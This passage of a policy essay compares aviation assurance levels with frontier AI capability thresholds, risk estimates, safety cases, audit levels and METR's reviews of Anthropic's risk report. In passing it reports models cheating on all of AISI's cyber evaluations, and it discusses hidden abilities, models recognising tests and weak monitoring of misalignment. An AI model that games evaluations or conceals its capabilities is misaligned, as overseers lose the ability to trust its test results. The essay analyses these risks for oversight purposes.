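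Critics see this as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop, and reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's argument about rivals is sound, but it makes the required safeguards depend partly on competition. No aviation regulator would accept competition as a reason to lower an assurance level.

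Abilities are also much harder to identify than functions. Designers decide that an aircraft should slow down on the ground, and they write a requirement for it. Testers discovered that GPT-6.2 Astra could defeat Zero Energy, which nobody had written as a requirement. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to go undefeated for a lot longer. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a much easier network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

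A model's measured ability also depends on the test. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability, and that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Tests can also understate what a model can do if testers don't use the right methods. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best (Anthropic, 2026).

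This makes the thresholds unstable. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. The FAA, by contrast, issued its 2024 guidance on system safety 14 years after receiving some of the recommendations behind it. Both speeds have drawbacks, but a framework that changes every few weeks makes it difficult to hold a developer to commitments it made a year earlier.

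### Can developers derive thresholds from acceptable risk?

Aviation's assurance levels come from a scale that begins with a judgement about acceptable risk, but capability thresholds for AI models usually don't start from one. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that a company first state how much added risk is too much, then use that figure to help set its capability thresholds. The company would still rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

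An invented example shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose regulators will accept one additional catastrophic biological attack per 1,000 years because of AI, and that 50 groups a year seriously attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most

0.001 ÷ 50 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

No trial with volunteers could detect a change this small. The number of attempts is also a guess. The permitted increase would be 1 in 5,000 if there were 5 attempts and 1 in 500,000 if there were 500. British regulators made a similar division for Concorde, but they started from a real accident record, and no such record exists for AI-assisted pandemics.

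The calculation is still worth doing because it requires a company to state how many attackers it assumes and how much help it considers tolerable. Outsiders can then dispute those numbers. A threshold based on whether a model could "significantly help" someone leaves both judgements hidden.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) goes further, with a method borrowed from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the steps from a model's abilities to a harm, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions for each. Broad bands are sensible because errors multiply along a path. If a path has five steps and each probability could be wrong by a factor of 3, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243. Aviation uses failure probabilities for parts that break, but regulators refuse to assign a failure rate to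 development errors, and a model's dangerous behaviour is much more like a development error than a worn part. The recorded assumptions may be more useful than the final risk estimate.

### Safety cases and assumed users

A safety case is another name for an assurance case. AISI defines it as covering an AI system only in one setting, such as a particular training run or product, so not knowing the model's uses is again a problem. One type of safety case, the inability argument, avoids this problem because the developer shows that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all, whatever product it is used in. Such an argument is the closest a general-purpose model could come to having an assurance level that holds across uses.

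An inability argument fails once the model becomes capable enough, and the Astra models have already passed that point for cyberattacks. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will work, which requires knowing who will use the model and how.

A developer could assume classes of user, much as a parts supplier assumes what kind of vehicle its part will go into. It might assess one version of the model for the general public and another for approved security firms, and state the limits of each. The developer has an advantage over the parts supplier because it can run the model on its own servers, check who is using it and withdraw access from anyone who breaks the terms.

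The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then remove the safeguards. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might protect for longer. AISI tested this on openly available protein models and found that the filtering worked, but might not last if someone trains the model further. The only prudent assumption about a model with public weights is that every class of user will have it without its safeguards.

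Assuming a set of users also lets a developer assess only the harms it has thought of. For example, a developer that assumes some users are hackers can assess whether the public version would assist them, but it can't work out from that assumption what harm a dropped decimal point would cause in a clinic.

### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels from 1 to 4. At level 1, outside auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At level 4, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

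Despite the similar name, an AI Assurance Level describes how far readers can trust an audit, not how carefully engineers must build something, as aviation's levels do. A regulator could require a deeper audit for a model that has crossed a more dangerous threshold. This would tie rigour to severity, as aviation does, without needing a list of the model's uses.

The objection is that auditors need something to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but for now even a deeper audit can only partly confirm that those tests would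 have found the problem.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

Reviews of Anthropic's latest risk report give some idea of what such assessments can achieve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, into eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat. Anyone who signs off an FHA has to believe the same of their own assessment. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

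In October, the independent evaluation group METR published a short review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

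So the conclusion rested mostly on an inability argument, which will not hold indefinitely. Anthropic lists several limitations: its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Each of these would weaken the part of the argument that the reviewers found most convincing.

A deeper review of a different section, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below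 an earlier version of that threshold, but had admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from the text. An aircraft manufacturer can't veto the FAA's findings. METR can't stop a company from using or releasing a model.

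In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes examining a whole company at regular intervals as a much more promising way to assess misalignment than judging a single model at its public release. By then, the developer may have been using the model internally for months, with the model able to access the company's code and research. An assessor who visits the company can see the model's permissions and the monitors on it, and can ask what would happen if the model misused those permissions.
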